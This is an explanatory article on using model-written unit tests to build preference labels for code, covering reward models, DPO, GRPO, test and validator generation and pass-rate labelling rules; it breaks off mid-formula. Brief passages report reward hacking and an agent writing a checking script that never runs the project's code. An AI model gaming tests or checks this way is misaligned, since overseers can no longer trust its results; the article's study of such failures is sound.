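# AI-written unit tests as a check on code answers in preference labelling

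## Preference labels and unit tests

A preference label records that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers of language models collect many of these labels to train and compare models. When the prompt asks for code, the label should depend heavily on whether each program works, which a reader often cannot tell by reading the code. One remedy is to have a language model write unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The test results can then decide the label or serve as evidence for whoever decides it. The method combines learning from human and AI feedback with automated software testing, two fields that developed separately.

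### How a comparison trains a model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave training on comparisons its modern form. The researchers wanted to train software agents on tasks whose reward was hard to write down. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a function to these comparisons to predict reward, and trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

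The procedure is much the same for language models. The model produces two answers to one prompt, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better one. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early switch from human to model judges, in which a "feedback model" supplied all the labels for harmlessness while people still supplied those for helpfulness. The rest of the training pipeline stayed the same. Cost is a large part of the appeal, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes ranking by AI as much cheaper and easier to scale than human feedback. AI ranking has not replaced human labels, however. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that model-written preference data performs comparably in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

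Neither sort of judge is fully reliable. Findeis, Weers and colleagues point out in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) that the order or length of the answers can sway a model judge, and that an assertive tone can sway a person's view of what is true. As a precaution, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model compare each pair of answers four times in random order and kept only the pairs whose average scores differed clearly, which left 66,000 pairs (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

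To turn such labels into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

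A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. They train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all labelled pairs. This loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. In the last stage, reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the trained model moves from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

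Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best solution to the RLHF problem ties each answer's reward to a ratio of two probabilities: the one that the trained model $\pi_\theta$ gives the answer, and the one that a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it. Putting that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that needs only the labelled pairs:

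$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

averaged over the dataset. Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, and $s(y)$ takes the place of the reward model's score. The two probabilities in it are those that the models give to answer $y$ for the prompt in question, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its reference. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair against its label. That is sensible if the label is right. If the label is wrong, it means that the pairs on which the model has the better ranking pull on it hardest.

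Neither loss depends on where the label came from. Lambert notes that in domains with an automatic test of correctness, developers can build pairs without a judge by taking a correct answer as the chosen one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. The obvious automatic test for a code answer is to run it.

### What a unit test checks

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with `fib(0) = 0` and `fib(1) = 1`. Lambert gives three tests for it:

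```python
assert fib(0) == 0
assert fib(1) == 1
assert fib(10) == 55
```

Each line calls the function on one input and compares the result with an expected output. If the two differ, the line raises an error and the test fails. The three lines form a test suite. A developer can give a program one point only if it passes every test, or give partial credit based on its pass rate, the fraction of tests it passes.

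A judge who compares two versions of `fib` can consider clarity, style and the explanation around the code, but may be wrong about whether the code works, since a judge who cannot follow the syntax tends to fall back on style. A unit test shows whether the code returned the expected output for a particular input, such as 55 for input 10. This evidence is far more solid than a judge's opinion, but also much narrower. A program that returns 55 for input 10 and returns any other input unchanged would pass all three tests. The plain recursive solution that Lambert shows as a correct answer also passes, although it would need about 40 billion function calls to compute `fib(50)`. Whether that slowness is a defect depends on what the user wanted, and the tests do not measure speed or readability.

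Programmers wrote tests of this kind by hand long before language models, and they also built tools to automate the work. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures. Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. Neither technique requires knowing the right output, which is the hard part of writing a test. A crash is a fault whatever the right output was, and a disagreement shows that at least one of the two programs is wrong. A language model can read a description in ordinary English and propose what the code should return. The older techniques are still useful for testing the checks themselves. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies them to automatic graders of mathematics, tool calls and code, by generating deceptive answers and comparing a buggy grader with a stricter one. The buggy graders repeatedly accepted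 incorrect answers.

### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers into programs that compare a final answer with a key, programs that execute the response, and language models that judge it. A test suite belongs to the second group. It can accept an incorrect answer or reject a correct one, and the table shows both errors with made-up counts for 100 answers, half of them correct.

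| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | True positive: 45 | False negative: 5 |
| **Answer is wrong** | False positive: 10 | True negative: 40 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the suite accepts, here 45 out of 50, or 0.9. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 10 out of 50, or 0.2. Subtracting the second from the first gives Youden's index, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, which is 0.7. A perfect suite has a $J$ of 1. A suite that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a $J$ of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative $J$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same three quantities to describe unit-test rewards for Python code.

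When a suite compares a correct program with a wrong one, $J$ is the chance of a right preference label minus the chance of a reversed one. If the suite's errors on the two programs are independent, it ranks the correct program higher with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and reverses the order with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so $J$ is 0.70. In the remaining cases both programs get the same verdict, which gives no label. The assumption of independence is generous, however, because both programs are run on the same tests, and one bad test can affect both verdicts.

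How far to trust a pass depends on the share of answers that are correct as well as on these rates. If only 10 of 100 answers are correct, a suite with the same TPR and FPR accepts 9 correct programs and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong. On hard prompts, where few answers are correct, even a modest FPR can therefore mean that many of the passing programs are wrong.

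A test suite's errors also differ from a tired human labeller's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Running the tests again therefore does not average the error away.

### Tests as a reward

Test results can also train a model without any preference label. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier replaces the reward model, and an answer earns a fixed reward if the verifier accepts it and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, introduced the method under that name. It covered mathematics and precise instruction following, with roughly 30,000 prompts, and left more complex verifiers to later work. *DeepSeek-R1* extended the approach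 to competition programming, using suites of predefined tests to determine the reward. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for such reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds answers that score well without being good. It used the 66,000 judged pairs described above only for general questions.

DeepSeek's training algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of the group:

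$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 pass the tests, each passing answer gets a score of about 1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all pass or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

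So GRPO is comparative too, and a pass in a mixed group works much like a preference for that answer over the ones that failed. Gupta and Joshi observe that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Under the formula, this amplification is strongest when only one answer passes. In a group of 16, that answer's score rises to about 3.9, and on a hard problem it may well be a wrong program that the tests failed to catch.

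### What the test writer has to go on

A program that fails a trustworthy test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats passing a coding problem's public tests as necessary for correctness but not sufficient. When a language model has written the tests, even a failure doesn't prove the program wrong, because the test itself may be wrong.

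The reason is that the model usually has only the prompt to work from. If the request for `fib` did not say where the sequence starts, a model that begins it with 1, 1 instead of the usual 0, 1 would write `assert fib(10) == 89`. If the user had the usual convention in mind, that test rejects a correct program and accepts one that starts with 1, 1, so the label is reversed. Even when all the expected outputs are right, the inputs may miss the case where a program breaks, as with the program that treats 10 as a special case. Then the wrong program passes, and the two candidates look equal.

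How much this matters depends on what else is available. DeepSeek needed tests for 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their own, so it had a model write programs to generate them. It also had contestants' past submissions, with the correct ones marked. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used the correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed flaws in the incorrect ones. A developer labelling two fresh answers to a new prompt has no such record. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, were closer to that developer's situation. They asked a model to "imagine" around 20 tests for each of about 124,000 coding questions, and found severe hallucinations among the results. To filter the tests, they had a stronger model write a program to answer each question and dropped every test that the program failed. They then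 dropped every question left with fewer than five tests, which removed about 30% of the questions. The filter probably caught many careless errors, but the stronger model was also working from the question alone, so tests based on a misreading that both models shared would have passed.

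## How a model writes and runs a test suite

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, or `None` if the list has no such value. To compare several candidate answers, a developer can have a language model write a test suite. The model specifies how the tests call the code, chooses inputs, and supplies an expected output for each. The developer then runs every candidate on every test and records the results in an outcome matrix, a table with one row per candidate and one column per test.

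The most reliable ways to get expected outputs come from programming contests, but a developer can use only some of them for a new prompt.

### Reading the prompt and fixing the signature

A test calls the answer's function by name. If one answer defines `second_largest(xs)` and another defines `find_second(numbers)`, a test that calls `second_largest` fails the second answer even if its logic is correct. The developer therefore needs to set the signature, meaning the function's name and arguments, before sampling any answers. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) had the model write starter code with the signature in the same response as the tests. Contest programs avoid the problem because they read text from standard input and print text back.

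The model also has to extract the rules from the prompt. The word "distinct" means `[4, 4, 3]` should give 3, and "or `None`" covers a list with a single value. The prompt does not specify how long the list can be or whether it can contain text. Testing an unstated case is risky because two reasonable programs may handle it differently.

### Choosing inputs

For this prompt a model might write five tests:

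```python
assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2    # T1: ordinary list
assert second_largest([5]) is None       # T2: single value
assert second_largest([4, 4, 3]) == 3    # T3: repeated maximum
assert second_largest([-1, -2]) == -2    # T4: negative values
assert second_largest([2, 2]) == 2       # T5: one distinct value
```

T1 is an ordinary case and the others are edge cases. T5's input is good, but its expected output is wrong. `[2, 2]` contains only one distinct value, so correct code returns `None`.

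All five inputs are short. Short inputs can expose most logic errors, but they can't show that a correct algorithm is far too slow. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give the example of a tree with weighted edges, where the task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program adds up the edge weights along the whole path for each node. On a random tree of 100,000 nodes, the paths are short and this takes only about a million additions. On a single chain of the same size, it takes about 5 billion. A test input has to be both large and chain-shaped to catch the slow program.

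A model can't type out inputs of that size. As Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *CodeContests+* (2025), a graph with a million vertices does not fit in its output. What it can write is a generator, a short program that produces the input. One for the second-largest task might look like this:

```python
import random

def generate(n, kind, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    if kind == "all_equal":
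        return [rng.randint(-10**9, 10**9)] * n
    if kind == "negative":
        return [rng.randint(-10**9, -1) for _ in range(n)]
    return [rng.randint(-10**9, 10**9) for _ in range(n)]
```

The call `generate(200_000, "negative", 7)` returns 200,000 negative numbers, and it returns the same ones every time because the seed fixes the random choices.

Wang and colleagues applied this approach to 11,690 contest problems. For each problem, the model wrote a generator and about 20 commands that run it with different settings. One problem is to connect up to seven marked squares of a flower garden with concrete while destroying as few flowers as possible. The commands for this problem produce, among others, a garden of one square, a garden with the maximum number of flowers on every square, and a large garden with marked squares in the corners. Adding a meaningless label to a command changes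 the seed and gives a new input of the same kind, so the suite can grow without more work by the model.

Random inputs can produce too many of the same answer. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer, for example, nearly all of them may lead to "yes", and a program that always prints "yes" would pass most of the tests. He et al. therefore had the model write a separate input generator for each category of answer. They also used generators designed to make particular flawed programs fail.

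Contest problems usually restrict their inputs, and a generator can break the restrictions. For example, a task about ordering jobs by their dependencies requires a graph without cycles. If the test graph has a cycle, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense and so fail the test. A validator is a program that checks each input against the rules in the prompt, so that the developer can discard or repair the bad ones. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the tests in CodeContests, an older dataset that had added tests by altering existing inputs, and found that only 67.1% were valid.

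The model also writes the validator, so the validator needs checking too. Wang and colleagues ran each one on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which must be valid. This catches a validator that is too strict, but not one that overlooks a rule. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested for both errors. The model wrote 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule, then wrote three validators, and the system kept the one that classified the most inputs correctly. For example, one problem involves fitting two perpendicular segments of a minimum length into a box. In a 4-by-4 box, a minimum of 5 is valid because the diagonal is about 5.66, but a minimum of 6 is invalid.

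However, the same model labelled all 40 inputs, so a rule that it misread could still go unnoticed. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) had human experts check a formal statement of each problem's input rules, and required every generator to come with a machine-checked proof that it never breaks them. This narrowed the range of problems, since the proof tool supports only part of the Rust programming language.

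### Obtaining expected outputs

A model could judge each result directly instead of writing expected outputs, but this is less common. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies. In 65, the model writes a check that another mechanism runs, and in 16, the model judges the results itself.

The easiest way to fill in an expected output is to have the model predict it, but the prediction can be wrong, as it was in T5. This error is typical. In *Nexus* (2025), 89% of the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, had a wrong expected output, and 11% had a bad input. Outputs for contest problems are harder to predict. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two small models predicted the same output as accepted solutions on only 28% to 59% of inputs.

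With a reference solution, the developer doesn't have to predict the expected outputs. They run a program believed correct on each input and record what it returns. Contest problems already have such programs. He et al. collected up to eight human-written solutions per problem and accepted the outputs only if two of the programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. For a fresh prompt, the model has to write the reference itself, and any bug in it carries over into the expected outputs. Suppose the model's reference for the second-largest task sorts the list, forgets to remove duplicates and takes the second value from the end. The expected output would then be 4 for T3 and 2 for T5. A candidate with the same bug would pass all five tests, and a correct candidate would fail those two.

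A slow but simple program is less likely to contain a bug like that. This one applies the definition directly, by looking for a value with exactly one distinct value above it:

```python
def slow_second_largest(xs):
    for x in xs:
        if len({y for y in xs if y > x}) == 1:
            return x
    return None
```

The slower reference program returns `None` for `[2, 2]`, which exposes the mistake in T5. It could need 40 billion comparisons on a list of 200,000 values, so it is only useful for small inputs. A developer can use it to check a faster reference on many small lists, then use the faster one for large lists.

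When Zhou and colleagues had a model invent new contest problems, they accepted a problem only if a fast and a slow solution to it agreed on every test, apart from those on which the slow one ran out of time. This raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. As with Zeng and colleagues' filter, though, agreement proves little if both programs are based on the same misreading of the problem.

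Some tasks have more than one right output. A set of *n* jobs can have up to *n*! valid orders, and a suite that stores just one of them would reject most correct programs. These tasks need a checker, a program that reads the input and the candidate's output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Many checkers are simple. One might accept any decimal number within a millionth of the expected value, and another might ignore the difference between "YES" and "yes". Tasks with multiple right answers aren't rare, since 25.4% of the problems in the dataset of He and colleagues needed a special judging function.

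The checker that Wang and colleagues published for the flower garden problem adds up the flowers under the candidate's concrete and compares the total with the reference solution's minimum. It then searches outwards from one marked square to confirm that the concrete connects all the others. Because it compares the totals first, it mishandles a plan that leaves squares unconnected and has a total below that minimum, reporting an error in the reference solution instead of marking the candidate's answer wrong.

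In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that replacing exact text comparison with a checker raised the TPR on every dataset they tried, but also slightly increased the share of wrong programs that passed. *Solvita* (2026), a system for solving contest problems, relies less on the reference because it prompts a model to write a checker that verifies the output independently. This avoids copying bugs from the reference, but it works best where an answer is easier to verify than to find. For example, a program can quickly confirm that an order respects every dependency, but confirming that a plan is optimal usually means solving the problem again.

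### Running the tests

Candidate code may crash, loop forever or delete files, so the developer runs it in an isolated environment, such as a container with no network access and limits on memory and time. Running each pair of candidate and test in a fresh process keeps one failure from affecting the other results.

The environment can also change the results. A program that finishes in time on an idle machine may time out on a busy one. Wang and colleagues ran more than 300 million executions on a cluster of 25,000 processor cores, and gave each execution two cores to itself to keep its speed consistent. *CodeHacker* (2026) uses the same compiler settings as the contest site Codeforces for its tests, because different settings could change which programs time out or crash.

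Among the wrong programs that He and colleagues collected, 30.0% of those written by language models failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by humans. A contest problem states its time limit, but an ordinary prompt rarely does, so the developer has to choose one. A generous limit still stops programs that hang, whereas a strict one adds a speed requirement that the user may never have had.

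Suppose three candidates arrive for the second-largest task:

```python
# Answer A
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None

# Answer B
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(xs)
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None

# Answer C
def second_largest(xs):
    first = second = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > first:
            first, second = x, first
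        elif first > x > second:
            second = x
    return None if second == 0 else second
```

Answer A is correct. Answer B forgets to remove duplicates. Answer C starts its two running maxima at 0, so it never notices a negative number. The five tests give this outcome matrix:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 (wrong) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.8 |
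| **Answer B** | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 0.8 |
| **Answer C** | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.6 |

No candidate passes every test, and A, the correct answer, ties with B, which is wrong. B passes T5 because its bug happens to match the mistake in the test, and the matrix does not show that T5 is faulty. If the developer corrected T5 to expect `None`, the pass rates of A, B and C would be 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8. A single wrong expected output has therefore hidden A's lead and put B ahead of C.

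### Agreement with official verdicts

Researchers can grade generated test suites against the verdicts that contest sites publish on submissions. Wang and colleagues did this with 1.72 million labelled submissions to 10,166 problems. They found that the old CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions on more than 4,000 problems, partly because of invalid inputs and partly because the dataset had no checkers. The largest version of the new suites accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and at most 10% of incorrect ones on almost twice as many problems as the old tests did.

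Zhou and colleagues later compared several test suites on 7,538 problems, each with 26 human submissions, half of them correct. The rates below are derived from their results. He and colleagues built the HardTests dataset.

| Test suites | Agreement with official verdicts | TPR | FPR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 53.7% | 7.7% | 0.46 |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 68.4% | 8.6% | 0.60 |
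| HardTests | 81.0% | 74.2% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 85.9% | 3.7% | 0.82 |

Half the submissions were correct, so a suite that accepted everything would score 50%, and 79.9% is only about 30 points above that. All four sets of suites rejected correct programs more often than they accepted wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues trace many of these rejections to invalid inputs, which is a good reason to work on the validator.

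These rates depend on the programs in the sample. Cai and colleagues measured the largest version of CodeContests+ on a different pool, after removing programs that failed to run properly, and got a TPR of 83.8% and an FPR of 10.7%, for a *J* of 0.73. Their own suites had a TPR of 89.4% and an FPR of 9.1%, for a *J* of 0.80, but that *J* is probably somewhat too high because they had used programs from the same pool to refine the tests.

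AutoCode did much better on 720 recent Codeforces problems, agreeing with 98.7% of official verdicts. However, its tests were written by a stronger model, GPT-5, and the submissions came from language models. Only a quarter of the submissions were correct, so a suite that rejected everything would have agreed with 75% of the verdicts. Even so, an FPR of 1.3% and a TPR of 98.8% are excellent. Zhou and colleagues also removed each of their three generators in turn: one for exhaustive small inputs, one for random and extreme inputs, and one for inputs that make slow programs time out. Agreement never fell by more than 0.3 percentage points, so the three kinds of input seem to catch many of the same errors.

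Official verdicts can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found a submission that passes all of Codeforces' own tests for one problem but prints 2 on a generated input whose correct answer is 3. A more serious limit for preference labelling is that the expected outputs in these suites came from known correct solutions, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a model can work out the right outputs for a new prompt.

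### When the code is a patch to a repository

Many coding tasks ask for a patch, a set of edits to an existing project, usually in response to a bug report. A test then has to fit the project's conventions and call its existing code. But the developer also has the unpatched project, a program known to be wrong, which a prompt for new code doesn't provide. A good test for the bug should fail on the unpatched project and pass once a patch has fixed the problem.

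*UTBoost* (2025) explains that SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, scores patches with two sets of tests. The "fail to pass" tests cover the reported bug. The "pass to pass" tests already pass before the patch and should still pass after it, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. In an outcome matrix for patches, the tests from both sets would be columns.

A developer labelling new patches has no confirmed fix to test against, and can only check that a new test fails on the old code. The Agentless scaffold uses this check to filter model-written scripts, but *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that it does not show that a script fails because of the reported issue. A script with a misspelt import would pass the check because it fails on any code, and would then reject every patch.

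*Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this check can mislead, using 340 issues in eight programming languages. The best system it tested, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, wrote at least one test that failed on the old code for 89% of the issues. For 79%, at least one test failed before the official fix and passed after it. The system fully succeeded on 65.3%, where it met that condition and none of its tests failed on the fixed code. This success rate was 82.5% in Python and 52.5% in C++, so results from Python alone are likely to be too optimistic.

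A test that fails before the fix and passes after it may still accept bad patches. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a bug in the mathematics library SymPy that left out brackets when printing certain fractions. One test checked only that the output differed from the known faulty text, so it accepted both the official fix and a patch that rewrote the expression without repairing the printer. A stricter test that compared the exact output on two expressions rejected the bad patch. The same study found that an agent that wrote a patch and its test together got both wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. This gap is a reason to write the tests before looking at any candidate patch.

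Isolation takes more work as well, because each project needs its own libraries, often in old versions. For *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent started from a bare Ubuntu container and installed missing pieces until the project's existing tests ran. The researchers then ran the relevant tests five times and discarded tasks with unstable results. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a tool with a weaker check, Repo2Run, which treats an environment as ready once it can find the tests, without running them. A broken environment can pass this check, and every candidate might then fail for reasons unrelated to its patch. An agent setting up an environment may also write a checking script that never runs the project's code. The *SWE-Universe* (2026) pipeline detects such scripts and sends them back for revision.

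All this preparation makes testing patches a lot of work. A judge that only reads the patch avoids that work, but its judgements can be less reliable, according to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026).

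## Turning test results into preference labels

With generated tests, it is unsafe to turn an outcome matrix into preference pairs by simply choosing the answer with the higher pass rate. One wrong expected output can reverse a label, and a lead of one test in 16 may not mean that an answer is better. Researchers therefore use stricter rules, which discard many possible pairs to make the remaining labels more reliable.

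Most of the rules below date from 2022 to early 2025, and researchers tried them on models that are now far behind the best, so the gains in benchmark scores may not carry over to current models. But how a wrong or missing test affects a rule's result follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model.

### Thresholds on the pass rate

In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues chose answers that passed every test and rejected answers that failed at least one. They dropped a prompt if no answer passed every test. GPT-4 wrote the tests, on average three to five per prompt, and the model being trained wrote 20 or 50 answers to each prompt.

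Under this rule a single bad test can disqualify every correct answer, so the tests needed a filter. GPT-4 wrote a reference solution with each set of tests, and the researchers discarded the tests if the solution failed them. On OSS-Instruct, a set of prompts that a model wrote from snippets of open-source code, 64% of the attempts survived. The share was 46% for Python requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 42% for Evol-Instruct, whose prompts are more complex. A failure doesn't show whether the solution or the tests were wrong, so the filter probably discarded some good tests as well.

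Zeng and colleagues used a more tolerant rule in *ACECODER*. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the pass rates of two answers to the same question, they chose answer $i$ over answer $j$ only when

$$s_i > 0.8, \qquad s_i > s_j + 0.4, \qquad s_j > 0.$$

The chosen answer has to pass more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate has to exceed the rejected answer's by more than 40 percentage points. The rejected answer has to pass at least one test, because the researchers found that many answers failed every test due to a small syntax error or a missing Python package, which is weak evidence about the program's logic.

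The right tolerance for failed tests depends on the length of the suite. After filtering, the *ACECODER* suites had about 16 tests each. If 5% of the expected outputs were wrong and the errors fell independently, a correct program would pass all 16 tests only 44% of the time, but it would pass at least 13, enough to clear the 80% threshold, 99% of the time. With four tests, it would pass them all 81% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would reject far fewer correct programs. However, the 80% threshold also means that a program that fails three correct tests out of 16 can still become a chosen answer.

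The second-largest-value task shows how the two rules apply to the same test results. Answer A is correct, B doesn't remove duplicates, and C mishandles negative numbers. Only T3 catches B's bug, and T5 has a wrong expected output that B happens to match.

| Tests in the suite | Pass rates of A, B and C | Labels under PLUM's rule | Labels under AceCoder's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 to T4 | 1.00, 0.75, 0.75 | A over B, A over C | none |
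| T1 to T5 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | none (prompt dropped) | none |
| T1, T2, T4, T5 | 0.75, 1.00, 0.50 | B over A, B over C | B over C |

When all the tests are right, PLUM's rule produces two correct labels, while AceCoder's produces none because it requires a 40-point margin and A leads by only 25. B and C each fail on one kind of input. Losing near misses like these matters because a human judge would also find it hard to spot their faults by reading the code.

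With T5 added to the suite, A no longer passes every test, so PLUM's rule discards the prompt. A also misses AceCoder's threshold, because its pass rate is exactly 0.8 and the rule requires more than 0.8. Both rules avoid a wrong label here but produce no useful one.

If T3 is missing and T5 stays, B gets a perfect score and PLUM's rule reverses the label between A and B. AceCoder's margin prevents this reversal, but its rule still chooses B over C, although both programs are wrong. The reversal took two faults in the suite, the missing T3 and the presence of T5. If T5 were missing as well, A and B would both pass every test, and PLUM's rule would treat them as equals.

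### Which wrong programs to reject

A pass-rate threshold doesn't determine which kind of failure makes a good rejected answer. Programs that don't run are easy to find without tests. Zhang and colleagues used only these programs as rejected answers and kept the chosen answers the same. In most cases, the resulting models did worse than models trained with rejected answers that had failed tests, and some did worse than before training.

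They also made wrong programs on purpose, by taking correct answers and introducing errors that left the syntax valid, such as swapping two arguments or shifting a loop by one. Training on these artificial mistakes lowered the average scores of all four models they tried it on, measured on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of exercises. Training on answers sampled from other models worked better, but not quite as well as training on the model's own. CodeQwen1.5-Chat, for example, scored 79.3% when trained on its own answers, between 77.3% and 79.0% when trained on those of four other models, and 73.9% when trained on the artificial mistakes.

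The most useful rejected answer therefore seems to be a program that runs but gives wrong results because of a mistake the model would make on its own. Finding such programs takes tests, since a syntax checker can't detect them. Because models make different mistakes, developers also can't expect one set of pairs to suit every model equally well.

### Letting answers and tests check each other

Both threshold rules give every test the same weight, including the wrong ones. An alternative is to estimate from the whole outcome matrix which tests are reliable. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this to pick one answer from many, without building training pairs, and later work on labelling adopted the idea.

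CodeT puts answers that pass exactly the same tests into one group. If $S_x$ is the set of answers in a group and $S_y$ is the set of tests that they pass, the group's score is

$$f(S) = |S_x| \cdot |S_y|.$$

The method then returns any answer from the group with the highest score. With this formula, five answers that pass one test score the same as one answer that passes five. Chen and colleagues thought the single answer was more likely to be correct, so in practice they used $\sqrt{|S_x|} \cdot |S_y|$, which gives the group of five a score of about 2.2 and the single answer a score of 5.

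The method assumes that wrong answers are diverse, so two of them seldom pass exactly the same tests by chance. In the second-largest task with all five tests, A, B and C each form a group of one. A and B tie on 4 points and C has 3. If the model then wrote two more correct answers, A's group would score $\sqrt{3} \times 4 \approx 6.9$ and win. Even without T3, where B passes four tests and A passes three, a group of two correct answers would win with about 4.2 points against B's 4. But forgetting duplicates is an easy mistake, and if most of the answers had B's bug, the same arithmetic would select B's group.

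Chen and colleagues found real cases of both kinds. One HumanEval problem asks whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 answers got the boundary case wrong and passed 226 generated tests, while a group of 61 correct answers passed only 218. The larger, correct group won. Another problem used ambiguous notation to ask for the sum of the first and last values in a list, and the winning group instead added up every value.

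In their ablation, tests written by a weak model lowered the score when used alone. The oldest of three versions of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 33.5% of HumanEval problems with a single answer. Ranking the groups only by the number of tests passed lowered this to 29.9%. Ranking them only by the number of answers raised it to 41.2%, and using both raised it to 44.5%. For the strongest version, the tests alone raised the score from 47.0% to 58.4%, and both together raised it to 65.8%. The researchers called a test "toxic" if the official solution fails it but some generated answer passes it. T5 fits this definition exactly. Stronger models wrote fewer toxic tests.

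Researchers still compare new methods with CodeT. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) runs it with up to 500 generated tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval, but only up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, because generating tests for these longer problems takes far more resources. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) instead uses the same agreement to decide which generated tests to discard.

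Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, turned mutual checking into a method for building pairs. They adapted PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page by the importance of the pages linking to it. Every answer and every test starts with a score of 1. In each round, an answer gains from the scores of the tests it passes, and a test gains from the scores of the answers that pass it:

$$c_i^{(t)} = (1-d)\,c_i^{(t-1)} + d\sum_j L_{ij}\,u_j^{(t-1)}$$

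$$u_j^{(t)} = (1-d)\,u_j^{(t-1)} + d\sum_i L_{ij}\,c_i^{(t-1)}$$

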